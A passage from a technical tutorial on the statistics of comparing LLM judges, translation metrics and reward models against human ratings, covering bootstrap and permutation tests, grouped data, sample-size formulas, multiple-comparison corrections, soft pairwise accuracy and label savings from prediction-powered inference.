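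*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) applies the method to LLMs and people who predicted the outcomes of 30 projects. It resamples the projects 10,000 times and recalculates the difference in Spearman's correlation for each of 253 pairs of forecasters. One expert's correlation was 0.25 higher than that of participants recruited on Prolific, a platform for online studies, but the p-value was 0.18. With only 30 projects, even a gap that large can easily be due to chance. Of the 253 differences, 96 were significant, though at a threshold of 0.10. About 25 would pass that threshold by chance if all the forecasters were equally good.

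### Several responses to the same prompt

The bootstrap does not require normally distributed scores, but it still requires independent items. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and level of difficulty, so they are not independent.

Suppose a team has 100 prompts with ten responses each. If it draws 1,000 individual responses with replacement, nearly every sample contains all 100 prompts, each about ten times. The samples then don't capture how the gap would change with different prompts, so the interval is too narrow. The team can fix this by drawing 100 prompts with replacement and keeping all ten responses each time a prompt is drawn. Each sample still has 1,000 responses, but they come from only about 63 different prompts.

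The size of the correction depends on how similar the responses to a prompt are in their effect on the gap. If ICC (the intraclass correlation) is the correlation between the contributions of two such responses and m is the number of responses per prompt, the variance of the gap is larger than with independent responses by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

| ICC | Independent responses that 1,000 grouped ones are worth | Width of the interval relative to independent responses |
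|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 526 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.2 |

Some evaluation data are strongly grouped by prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The two sets of scores had an overall correlation of 0.47, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Because of this grouping, Landesberg resampled whole prompts. If the scores were normally distributed, these figures would imply an ICC of about 0.56 for the overall correlation, so an interval that treated all 20,000 responses as independent would have to be about 1.6 times as wide. At the same ICC, 1,000 responses with ten per prompt would be equivalent to about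 165 independent ones. The ICC may be different for the gap between two evaluators, because some prompt effects are common to both.

In other data the effect is small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by LLMs, ranks models from 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. The comparisons within a group all involve the same four proposals. Resampling whole groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.05 to 0.12. The most common ranking of the models was the same under both methods.

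Items can be related through a shared topic or source document, as well as a shared prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive LLM judges are to the wording of their instructions, has 250 relevance items from 50 search topics and 250 coherence items from 92 SummEval documents. Its main confidence intervals come from resampling individual items. Resampling whole topics and documents in a later check required no new judge calls and left all the conclusions unchanged. In general, a team should resample the largest groups within which items are related.

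The common standard-error formulas for grouped data apply to averages, not correlations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives this as its reason for bootstrapping over the original examples, each of which it had used to generate several test cases. It uses only 100 bootstrap samples, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme values. Several thousand samples take little more computation and give more stable limits.

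Resampling whole questions would give a single estimate of the p-value for the two local judges in the previous section, instead of a range of possible values from 0.22 to 0.48.

### Drawing systems, inputs or both

When several systems answer the same inputs, their scores form a grid with one row per system and one column per input. The 2021 paper by Deutsch and colleagues, which also gave the formulas for system-level and within-prompt correlation, describes three ways to resample this grid.

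| Drawn with replacement | Held fixed | The interval applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Systems | The same systems on new inputs |
| Systems | Inputs | New systems on the same inputs |
| Systems and inputs | Nothing | New systems on new inputs |

In the last case, we draw N rows and M columns and keep the scores where they intersect. A team can hold the systems fixed if it wants a judge for monitoring its three current models, but it needs to draw both rows and columns if it will use the judge on models it hasn't trained yet.

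Deutsch and colleagues tested how well the intervals apply to new data. They randomly split a dataset's systems and inputs into two halves and used one half to calculate a 95% interval for the correlation of QAEval, a metric that scores a summary by whether it answers questions about its content. Then they checked whether the interval contained QAEval's correlation on the other half, which had different systems and inputs. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three datasets. The first three columns of the table are for system-level correlation and the last is for within-prompt correlation.

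| Method | TAC'08 (58 systems) | SummEval (16) | REALSumm (25) | Within-prompt, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% | 100% |
| Drawing systems | 76% | 81% | 80% | 72–73% |
| Drawing inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% | 62–73% |
| Drawing both | 82% | 98% | 94% | 88–93% |

Confidence intervals built by resampling only the inputs contained the held-out system-level correlation in 58% to 70% of trials, compared with 82% to 98% when both inputs and systems were resampled. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that resampling both generalises best, and infer that the choice of systems causes more of the variation than the choice of inputs.

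They took 95% as the ideal, but this target is too high. A 95% interval should contain the population's correlation 95% of the time, but the correlation on the other half has its own sampling error. If both halves have normally distributed errors of the same size, a correct interval contains the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, drawing only the inputs still makes system-level intervals much too narrow. Drawing only the systems comes close, and drawing both is about right on TAC'08 but makes the intervals too wide on the other two datasets. Part of this excess width arises because the method draws rows and columns separately, which counts the random error in single scores about three times.

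The intervals from drawing both can be very wide. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the interval for system-level Kendall's τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could misorder between 8% and 55% of system pairs. On TAC'08, which has more than three times as many systems, the interval ran from 0.49 to 0.74.

### The permutation test

The bootstrap asks how much the observed gap might vary. A permutation test instead builds a distribution of gaps for the case in which the two evaluators are interchangeable, and checks whether the observed gap stands out from it:

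1. Standardise each evaluator's scores, so that a scale from 1 to 5 and a scale from 0 to 100 become comparable.
2. Calculate the observed gap, r1h − r2h.
3. Toss a coin for each item. If it lands heads, swap the two evaluators' scores for that item. The human score stays where it is.
4. Recalculate both correlations and the gap.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 k times, always starting from the original scores. Count the number of times, c, that the new gap is at least as large as the observed one in either direction.
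6. The p-value is (c + 1)/(k + 1).

Adding 1 to both c and k counts the original arrangement as one of the possible ones. The algorithm published by Deutsch and colleagues is one-sided and divides c by k without adding 1, so it can give a p-value of zero. With 1,000 random arrangements, the smallest defensible p-value is 1/1,001.

With five responses, there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, so we can check them all. Judges 1 and 2 had a gap of 0.10, and 18 of the 32 patterns produce a gap at least that large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 18/32 = 0.56, compared with 0.66 from the Williams test.

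On a grid of systems and inputs, a team can toss one coin for each score, each input (swapping the scores of all systems on it) or each system (swapping its scores on all inputs). The choice again determines what the result applies to. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) swapped whole inputs to compare 21 translation metrics on 14 systems in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. They found 163 of 210 differences significant when they measured agreement with humans by soft pairwise accuracy, and 108 with ordinary pairwise accuracy. These results apply to the same 14 systems on other texts.

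### Exchangeability is more than equal correlations

A permutation test is exact if the evaluators' scores are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them on any item leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. This is a stronger condition than having the same correlation with humans, because two evaluators can have the same correlation even if one spreads its scores evenly and the other gives almost every item a top score.

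Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) explain in *Randomization Inference* that, under exchangeability, a permutation test with a threshold of 0.05 rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Without exchangeability, the error rate can be wrong even in very large samples. In their example of comparing two groups' means, the test can reject a true null hypothesis almost every time if the groups differ enough in size and variance.

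Standardising gives the two evaluators' scores the same mean and spread, but their distributions can still have different shapes. The problem is easiest to see when one evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts and the other a continuous score. Suppose a judge rejects five of 100 responses. After standardisation, each "no" becomes −4.36 and each "yes" becomes 0.23, while the other evaluator's scores are mostly between −2 and 2. Swapping gives the other evaluator values of −4.36 that it would never produce, and gives the judge intermediate values that don't exist on its scale. The swapped gaps then depend heavily on which evaluator receives each of the five extreme values. They compare two artificial mixtures of scores instead of two evaluators of equal quality, and with so few rejections the p-value can be quite inaccurate.

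With many independent items, the swap test's error rate should be close to correct for Pearson's r. A swap essentially reverses the sign of that item's contribution to the gap, and Ritzwoller and colleagues show that a test of a mean by random sign changes approaches the correct error rate even if the contributions are not symmetric around zero. The error rate is most likely to be wrong in small samples where one verdict is rare. The bootstrap is also unreliable in such samples. If only two of a judge's 100 verdicts are "no", 13% of bootstrap samples contain neither, and the judge's correlation is undefined in those samples.

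Studentising the gap, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error in the original data and after every swap, can make a permutation test more reliable. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) describes a related case, the test of a single correlation. The usual permutation test assumes that the two variables are independent, so its error rate can be wrong if they are uncorrelated but still dependent. The studentised version has the right error rate in large samples.

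Mrkvička and Radimský (2026), in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*, propose swapping ranks instead of scores. In the five-response example, response B has judge 1's third-lowest score, 3, and judge 2's second-lowest, 62. After a swap, B has judge 1's second-lowest score, 2, and judge 2's third-lowest, 64, so each judge's scores stay on its own scale.

They simulated 30 items with strongly skewed target values, one normally distributed predictor and one skewed predictor. Before the skewing, the two predictors tracked the target equally closely. At a threshold of 0.05, the Williams test was significant in 11% to 13% of cases, the paired bootstrap in about 8% and the rank swap in about 5%. They fault the bootstrap for measuring variation around the observed gap instead of around zero.

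These figures somewhat exaggerate the errors of the first two tests, because the null hypothesis of equal Pearson correlations was slightly false. Skewing the data changes Pearson correlations, and the distributions Mrkvička and Radimský list imply that the skewed predictor's correlation with the target was about 0.03 higher than the other's. The rank swap tests whether the two evaluators' rankings are interchangeable, not whether their Pearson correlations are equal. It also doesn't cover a yes-or-no judge paired with a reward model, because one version is for continuous scores and the other is for two predictors with the same set of categories.

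### Which test detects a real difference?

Deutsch and colleagues measured the power of each test by comparing ROUGE-1 with an almost certainly worse version, calculated from a random k% of each summary's words. They counted how often each test found ordinary ROUGE-1 better in 1,000 trials on SummEval. The permutation test that swaps single scores, which they call permuting both systems and inputs, had the highest power for every k. The bootstrap that resamples both systems and inputs had less power, and almost none at the system level. The Williams test almost never found a difference.

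They attributed the Williams test's failure to ROUGE-1's low correlations, about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 within prompts. They checked this on the German–English metrics in the 2019 translation contest, whose correlations averaged 0.9. The Williams test found 81 of the 231 differences between these metrics significant. After they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three remained significant.

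But the shift makes the gap harder for any test to detect. Take two metrics with r1h = 0.92, r2h = 0.88 and r12 = 0.95, and lower both correlations with humans by 0.30. The gap is still 0.04, but the share of the variance in human scores that the two metrics together leave unexplained rises from 15% to 61%, which halves t. In *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, García‐Pérez (2024) simulated ten formula tests and found the Williams test the most accurate for normally distributed data. The five tests with acceptable error rates had virtually identical power, and all five lost power as the two correlations moved closer to zero. Weak correlations therefore explain part of the result, but the Williams test is not especially sensitive to them. SummEval also has only 16 systems, which is very few for any test that treats systems as a sample.

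A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured only power. A test can also detect more differences because it produces more false positives, and swapping single scores may do this at the system level. When a coin flip decides whether to swap each score, about half of a system's scores are swapped. Over many inputs, the two evaluators' averages for that system then approach the midpoint between their original averages. The gaps computed after swapping shrink towards zero, so almost any observed gap looks significant, even though there are still only a few systems.

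Suppose two evaluators are equally good across all possible systems, but each has its own biases for and against particular ones. They score 16 systems on 100 inputs. The standard deviation is 1 for true quality across systems, 0.75 for each evaluator's biases, and 2 for the random error in each score. Each evaluator's system-level correlation with true quality is then about 0.79 across all possible systems. The gap between the two correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.11 from one set of 16 systems to the next, but the standard deviation of the swapped gaps is only about 0.03. The test would therefore report a significant difference about half the time, although neither evaluator is better.

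Deutsch and colleagues expect results from this test to generalise to new systems as well as new inputs. The example suggests that at the system level they hold only for the systems tested. That limit would also apply to their own comparison, in which BERTScore and QAEval were significantly better than several other metrics at the system level on TAC'08 and SummEval. The pattern did not hold on REALSumm, where versions of ROUGE did well. Deutsch and colleagues suspect the change came from how the summaries were selected, but the different set of systems may also have contributed.

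### Choosing a test

The paired bootstrap is a good default when there are many independent items, such as one response to each of several hundred prompts. It gives an interval as well as a p-value, and it works for any coefficient. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for comparing two models' average scores when the scores are graded. In simulations designed to give a power of 0.80, the paired bootstrap and two other tests had a median power of 0.79. The Williams test should lead to a similar conclusion if the scores are close to normal. If they are heavily skewed or contain outliers, collecting more items won't make the Williams test reliable, because García‐Pérez found that its false-alarm rate under such distributions got worse as samples grew.

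Running more than one test is worthwhile in small samples. Zhang and Traum report that one person's ratings of 40 dialogues correlated at 0.487 with ChatGPT-o1's scores and at 0.081 with BLEU's, and the Williams test of the difference gave p = 0.041. A bootstrap could put a p-value that close to the threshold on the other side. Tests can also disagree in larger studies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, after correction for multiple comparisons, Gemini's lead over another judge on a set of dialogues was significant with the bootstrap, but a test on pairs gave p = 0.19.

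When each prompt has several responses, both methods should treat the prompt as the unit. The bootstrap then draws whole prompts, and the permutation test randomly swaps or keeps the two evaluators' scores for all of a prompt's responses together. A dataset of ten prompts with 100 responses each therefore has only ten units, which is too few for a trustworthy interval.

No test works well with few systems. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, advised researchers to include at least five systems and use the Williams test. Five is the minimum for showing that a single correlation differs from zero, but far too few for comparing two. Almost 10% of samples of five systems drawn with replacement contain only two different systems, and a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1 (or undefined if they tie). A permutation test that swaps the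 two metrics' scores for whole systems has only 32 possible patterns, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and no gap can be significant at the 0.05 level.

A team in that position can add systems, including older versions of its own models, or limit its claim. It can hold the systems fixed and resample only the inputs to test whether one judge agrees better with humans about these five systems. The result may be enough for choosing among those five, but it provides little evidence of how the judges would rank a sixth.

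## Sample size and the ranking of many evaluators

Before collecting human labels, a team can use the Williams formula to work out how many it needs. The number is often several times what published comparisons use, and it grows when the team compares dozens of evaluators instead of two.

### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size when that gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The Williams statistic t varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1, so to exceed the threshold of 1.96 in 80% of samples it has to average 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting t to 2.80 in the formula and solving for the number of items gives

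n ≈ 3 + 7.85 × [2K + r̄²(1 − r12)³] / [(r1h − r2h)²(1 + r12)],

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 (before rounding), and K and r̄ are the same as before.

Tang and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Qwen3 Max in GroupToM-Bench. If r12 is 0.8, K is 0.1417, the square bracket is 0.2876 and the denominator is 0.0025 × 1.8 = 0.0045, so n is about 505. The next table keeps the better evaluator's correlation at 0.76 and varies the gap.

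| Gap | r12 = 0.6 | r12 = 0.8 | r12 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19,800 | 11,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 5,100 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 880 | 505 | 270 |
| 0.10 | 240 | 135 | 70 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. If each judge scored its own set of responses, detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 1,320 items per judge, whatever r12 was. Weak evaluators take more items to tell apart. With r12 = 0.8, distinguishing correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 takes about 1,060 items, twice as many as distinguishing 0.76 and 0.71.

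GroupToM-Bench used 100 responses. If the population gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 Max is 0.05, a sample of that size would detect it 15% of the time with r12 = 0.6, 23% with 0.8 and 40% with 0.9. With r12 = 0.8, an observed gap must be about 0.08 or more to reach significance, so any significant result would overstate a population gap of 0.05 by at least 60%.

A team can measure r12 before collecting any labels, because it only has to run both evaluators on unlabelled responses. It has to guess r1h, perhaps from a small pilot study. For the gap, it should use the smallest difference that would change its decision rather than the pilot's estimate, since a gap measured on 50 items is mostly noise. The formula also assumes independent items, so with several responses per prompt the team should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, as in the previous section.

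### Correcting for many comparisons

Han and colleagues compared 54 judges, which form 54 × 53/2 = 1,431 pairs. If all 54 were equally good and a team tested every pair at the 0.05 level, it could expect about 72 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,431 tests, a difference counts as significant only if p is below 0.05/1,431 = 0.000035, which corresponds to a t of about 4.14 instead of 1.96. The probability of even one false positive is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' false positive probabilities. This holds however strongly the tests depend on each other, and they are dependent here because many of them share the same judges and human labels.

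The correction reduces power, so detecting the gap between 0.76 and 0.71 with r12 = 0.8 takes about 1,590 items instead of 505. A team can limit this increase by running fewer tests. If it only wants to know whether any of 53 candidates differs from its current judge, it needs 53 tests and the threshold is 0.00094, but it has to name that judge before it sees the results.

Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences:

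1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All the differences before it are significant.

Suppose a team compares four candidates with its current judge and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so only one difference is significant. Holm's thresholds, applied from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so three differences are significant. Software can sort the p-values, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni instead.

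Permutation tests need more random swaps when the threshold is this strict. With 1,000 swaps, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so no pair among 54 judges could pass, however large its gap. The team would need at least 28,619 swaps per test. Common practice is far from this. In the WMT25 contest, Lavie and colleagues ranked 45 evaluators (990 pairs) in their main table, using 1,000 resamples per test and a threshold of 0.05 for each pair. Many of those evaluators clearly differ, so most of the significant results are probably right, but a single significant result between close competitors is weak evidence.

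### Why the top score is usually too high

An evaluator can rank first because it is good, because it was lucky with the sample, or both. The winner tends to have been luckier when there are more candidates.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that 54 judges are equally good, each with a population correlation of 0.70 with humans, and that any two judges correlate with each other at 0.80. Fisher's transformation turns 0.70 into 0.867, and with 100 items each judge's transformed value has a standard error of 1/√97 = 0.102. The judges share part of that error because they score the same items. By the formula for c, the errors of two judges correlate at 0.65, so the part that differs between judges has a standard deviation of 0.102 × √(1 − 0.65) = 0.060. The largest of 54 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.28, so the top-ranked judge's transformed value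 averages 0.867 + 2.28 × 0.060 = 1.00, which converts back to r = 0.76. The same calculation gives r = 0.62 for the judge in last place.

The table gives the winner's average correlation for other numbers of judges and items. The correct value is 0.70 in every cell.

| Equally good judges | 100 items | 400 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
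| 54 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the overestimate smaller, but the best few are often close. The top four judges in the study by Han and colleagues were only 0.006 apart. If four equally good judges correlated with each other at 0.9, chance alone would spread their results by about 0.007 on the study's 1,994 answers, so the order of these four means very little.

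Different prompts for the same judge count as candidates too. A developer who tries ten wordings of the grading instructions and reports the best correlation has selected from ten candidates, even if the paper mentions only one judge.

The remedy is to measure the winner again on items that played no part in choosing it. Its expected correlation on those items is its population value (0.70 in the example). New items also solve most of the multiple-comparison problem. A team can screen all 54 judges on a few hundred items, keep the best two, and compare only those two on new items. That is a single test at the 0.05 level, so about 505 new items are enough to detect a gap of 0.05 at r12 = 0.8, compared with 1,590 for testing every pair. The new items can be used for only one such comparison, because if the team dislikes the result and tries a third judge on them, they become part of the selection.

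If all the candidates have scored the same items and cost the same, the judge with the highest correlation is still the best guess, but readers should discount the correlation reported for it.

### Groups of joint winners

The WMT contest long declared a metric a winner if no other metric significantly outperformed it, so several metrics could win jointly. The 2017 contest covered 14 submitted metrics and seven standard ones (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017, *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*). Wei counted nine joint winners in Chinese-to-English translation.

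A group of joint winners that large reflects the test more than the metrics. A metric is a joint winner if the data did not show it to be worse than another, so less data produces more joint winners, and with few enough systems every metric would be one.

Such groups also lack clear boundaries, because two evaluators can differ significantly from each other even when neither differs significantly from a third. Suppose four evaluators score 150 items. A, B and C correlate with each other at 0.8, while D, a different kind of evaluator, correlates with each of them at only 0.5. The p-values come from the Williams test.

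| Evaluator | r with humans | r with A | p-value against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | | |
| B | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.064 |

A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from A or from C (p = 0.22). No grouping of the three can therefore separate every pair that differs significantly and keep together every pair that doesn't.

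At WMT25, the organisers, Lavie and colleagues, went down the list from the highest score and gave every evaluator rank 1 until they reached one that differed significantly from at least one evaluator above it. That one started rank 2, and so on. Applied to A, B and C, this method puts A and B in rank 1 and C in rank 2, although B and C don't differ significantly. The organisers point out that this can happen. A reader who wants to compare two particular evaluators should therefore look up the test for that pair and ignore the ranks.

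Another problem is that evaluator D is a joint winner and C isn't, even though both have the same correlation with humans. This happens only because D resembles A less. Counting significant wins has the same flaw, which is why Graham and Baldwin warned against it. A table of each evaluator's gap from the top one, with a confidence interval for each gap, avoids the problem because it shows how wide D's interval is.

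### Soft pairwise accuracy

Changing the measure of agreement can also separate more evaluators. From 2021 to 2023, WMT used pairwise accuracy to evaluate metrics at the level of whole systems. This measure gives a metric full credit or none for each pair of systems, even when humans can hardly tell the two apart.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, also takes into account how certain each preference is. For N systems,

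SPA = average over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs i, j of [1 − |pʰᵢⱼ − pᵐᵢⱼ|].

Here, pʰᵢⱼ is a one-sided p-value for system i being better than system j according to the human scores, and pᵐᵢⱼ is the same for the metric's scores. To compute each p-value, one randomly swaps the two systems' scores text by text, repeats this for 1,000 rounds, and takes the share of rounds in which i's lead is at least as large as its actual lead. The value is near 0 if i is clearly better, near 1 if i is clearly worse, and about 0.5 if they are tied.

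| Human p | Metric p | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |

The metrics in the second and third rows are nearly identical, and both show almost no difference between two systems that humans clearly separate. Pairwise accuracy is 1 for one and 0 for the other because their p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.5, while SPA changes only from 0.59 to 0.49. In the last row, the systems are tied according to both the human ratings and the metric. SPA gives nearly full credit for this agreement, while pairwise accuracy gives none.

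This is also why SPA produces more significant comparisons between metrics. With a slightly different set of texts, many close pairs of systems would flip between 0 and 1, which adds noise to a metric's pairwise accuracy. Under SPA, the scores for those pairs would change only a little. Pairwise accuracy also has few possible values. The 14 English-to-German systems of 2022 form 91 pairs, and pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, including a five-way tie. SPA gave each of the 21 metrics a different score.

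Across six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, SPA increased the number of significant comparisons by 31% on average (range 18% to 51%) and the number of rank groups by 40%. It was also more stable when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the systems. WMT adopted SPA as its official system-level measure in 2024 and kept it in 2025. That year, SPA divided the evaluators into 20 ranks, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy on the same data.

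A measure that finds more significant differences is less noisy, but it doesn't necessarily capture what a developer needs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call SPA a heuristic because a p-value depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the difference. With enough texts, almost every p-value would be close to 0 or 1, and SPA would reduce to pairwise accuracy.

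On six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, system-level Pearson correlation separated 79% of all pairs of metrics at the 0.05 level, compared with 70% for SPA and 59% for Kendall's τ. Pearson's r separated more pairs than SPA in every dataset. Part of that advantage may come from very weak systems, whose large score differences dominate r and barely change from one set of texts to another. These results apply only to the systems tested.

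### How large a gap matters

With 11,700 items, a gap in correlation of 0.01 would usually be statistically significant, but it might make no practical difference. One way to judge its practical value is to estimate how many human labels the better evaluator would save.

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human labels with many evaluator scores. Suppose a team wants to know the average human rating of a chatbot's answers. People have rated 100 answers, with an average of 3.6. A judge gives the same 100 answers an average of 4.0, but gives 10,000 unlabelled answers only 3.8. The 100 answers therefore seem to be somewhat better than usual, and the team corrects for this:

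estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers).

With λ = 1, this is 3.6 + (3.8 − 4.0) = 3.4. If the judge always scores too high by the same amount, that bias appears in both averages and cancels. The weight λ controls how much the team relies on the judge, and the team can estimate the best value from the labelled answers.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives how many labels this saves. With the best λ and plentiful evaluator scores, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times that of the human average alone, so the team needs 1 − r² times as many labels for the same precision. For r = 0.76, that is 1 − 0.578 = 42% of the original number, and for r = 0.71 it is 50%. The saving is smaller if unlabelled answers are scarce. The table shows how many labels can replace 1,000, calculated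 with the paper's exact formula.

| Unlabelled answers | r = 0.76 | r = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Practically unlimited | 422 | 496 |
| 10,000 | 447 | 521 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 704 |

The gap of 0.05 thus saves about 74 labels in every 1,000. The same gap saves more labels when the evaluators are stronger. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the labels from 190 to 98, while going from 0.35 to 0.40 cuts them only from 878 to 840. Noisy labels also limit the saving. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.5, r can't exceed 0.71, so even a perfect evaluator would save no more than half the labels.

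In this formula, r is the correlation over the responses whose average the team wants to estimate, usually the responses of one system. A correlation pooled over several systems can be higher or lower.

### Savings when comparing two systems

Developers more often want to know which of two systems is better, and the savings are much smaller for that comparison. If both systems answer the same inputs, the team estimates the average difference between their human scores. The formula still applies, but r is now the correlation between the human score differences (system 1 minus system 2 on each input) and the evaluator's score differences. The figures of 42% and 50% therefore don't apply to this comparison.

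Gao and colleagues average the square of this correlation over all pairs of systems and call the result the prediction-powered saving ratio. A ratio of 0.15 means that the metric saves about 15% of the labels. In five of their six datasets, the best metric saved between 9% and 19%. These are some of the results for English-to-German translation in 2022, where MetricX and COMET-20 are trained metrics:

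| Metric | System-level r | Average r within one system | Labels saved in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX XL (MQM version) | 0.939 | 0.540 | 15.5% |
| MetricX XXL (DA version) | 0.972 | 0.470 | 13.6% |
| COMET-20 | 0.964 | 0.403 | 9.1% |
| YiSi-1 | 0.897 | 0.280 | 3.8% |
| chrF | 0.848 | 0.231 | 2.7% |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 0.195 | 1.3% |

The metric with a system-level correlation of 0.97 saves less than one label in seven, and the metric that saves the most ranks only fifth by system-level r. The savings follow the correlation within one system more closely, but they are smaller than its square would suggest (0.54² is 29%). Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes what the two translations share, such as the difficulty of the source text, and metrics detect these shared properties better than they detect which translation is better. Depending on the dataset, the average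 correlation over all metrics and pairs of systems was between 0.17 and 0.25 for score differences and between 0.27 and 0.43 for the scores of a single system.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by treating each full dataset as the population and repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones. Combining human and metric scores consistently gave more statistical power than using human scores alone. With GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, 95% confidence intervals from the metric scores alone contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

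They also counted how many labels each metric actually saved in reaching 80% power. Across the metrics in a dataset, this number had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the saving ratio, so the ratio is a good guide to which metric to use. Having both systems translate the same texts often mattered more than the choice of metric. Using different texts for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

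In simulations with 20 labelled inputs and two equally good systems, the standard test based on the normal distribution wrongly found a difference in up to 12% of cases instead of 5%. The rate was 10% even when the scores were normally distributed, because 20 labels are too few to estimate λ and the variances well. With a permutation test, the rate stayed close to 5%. The experiments cover only translation and ignore disagreement between human raters, so the savings for chatbot answers may be different.

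A team can use these figures to decide how much effort to put into choosing a judge. Showing that a judge with r = 0.76 is better than one with r = 0.71 takes about 505 labels if r12 is 0.8. Using the worse judge adds about 74 labels to each evaluation that would need 1,000 labels to estimate one system's average without a judge. If the team collects labels only for the comparison, it takes about seven such evaluations to save as many as it used. A team that needs human labels anyway can do better by scoring those responses with both judges, using whichever has the higher correlation so far, and accumulating evidence about the gap across evaluations.

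## Whether a higher correlation predicts better trained models

Developers mostly want a reward model for training, so the quality of the resulting language model matters most. Testing this directly requires a separate training run for each reward model, and people then have to compare the resulting language models. An easier substitute is to measure how well each reward model agrees with human preferences on a fixed set of responses. This identifies bad reward models fairly well, but it is much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

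### Nine training runs and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) carried out the most direct test with real people. Their benchmark, PPE, contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors on pairs of answers from 20 language models. They also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models score them. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's highest-scored response with a randomly chosen other one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more likely and the others less likely.

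Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine copies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes. The copies' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216. On the site's scale, a 44-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 56% of comparisons. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was rated 1,178, so training with four of the nine reward models did not raise its rating.

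Frick and colleagues then asked which measure of agreement on the 16,038 votes had predicted these ratings. Accuracy counts single votes, leaving out ties, while row-wise Pearson compares win rates. Let hᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons between language models i and j in which people preferred i, and wᵢⱼ the share in which the reward model did. Each set of shares forms a table with 20 rows. The measure correlates the two tables row by row, and the final figure is presumably the average:

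row-wise Pearson = (1/20) Σᵢ [Corr of (wᵢⱼ, hᵢⱼ) over the other 19 models j].

A reward model can get win rates right and still make mistakes on individual pairs. If people prefer model i to model j in 60 of 100 comparisons, a reward model that also prefers i in 60 has exactly the right win rate. But those may not be the same 60 comparisons, and the reward model could agree with people on as few as 20 of the 100.

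The table shows how strongly each measure's values for the nine reward models correlate with the ratings of the nine trained models. The correlations come from the published scores and the intervals from Fisher's transformation.

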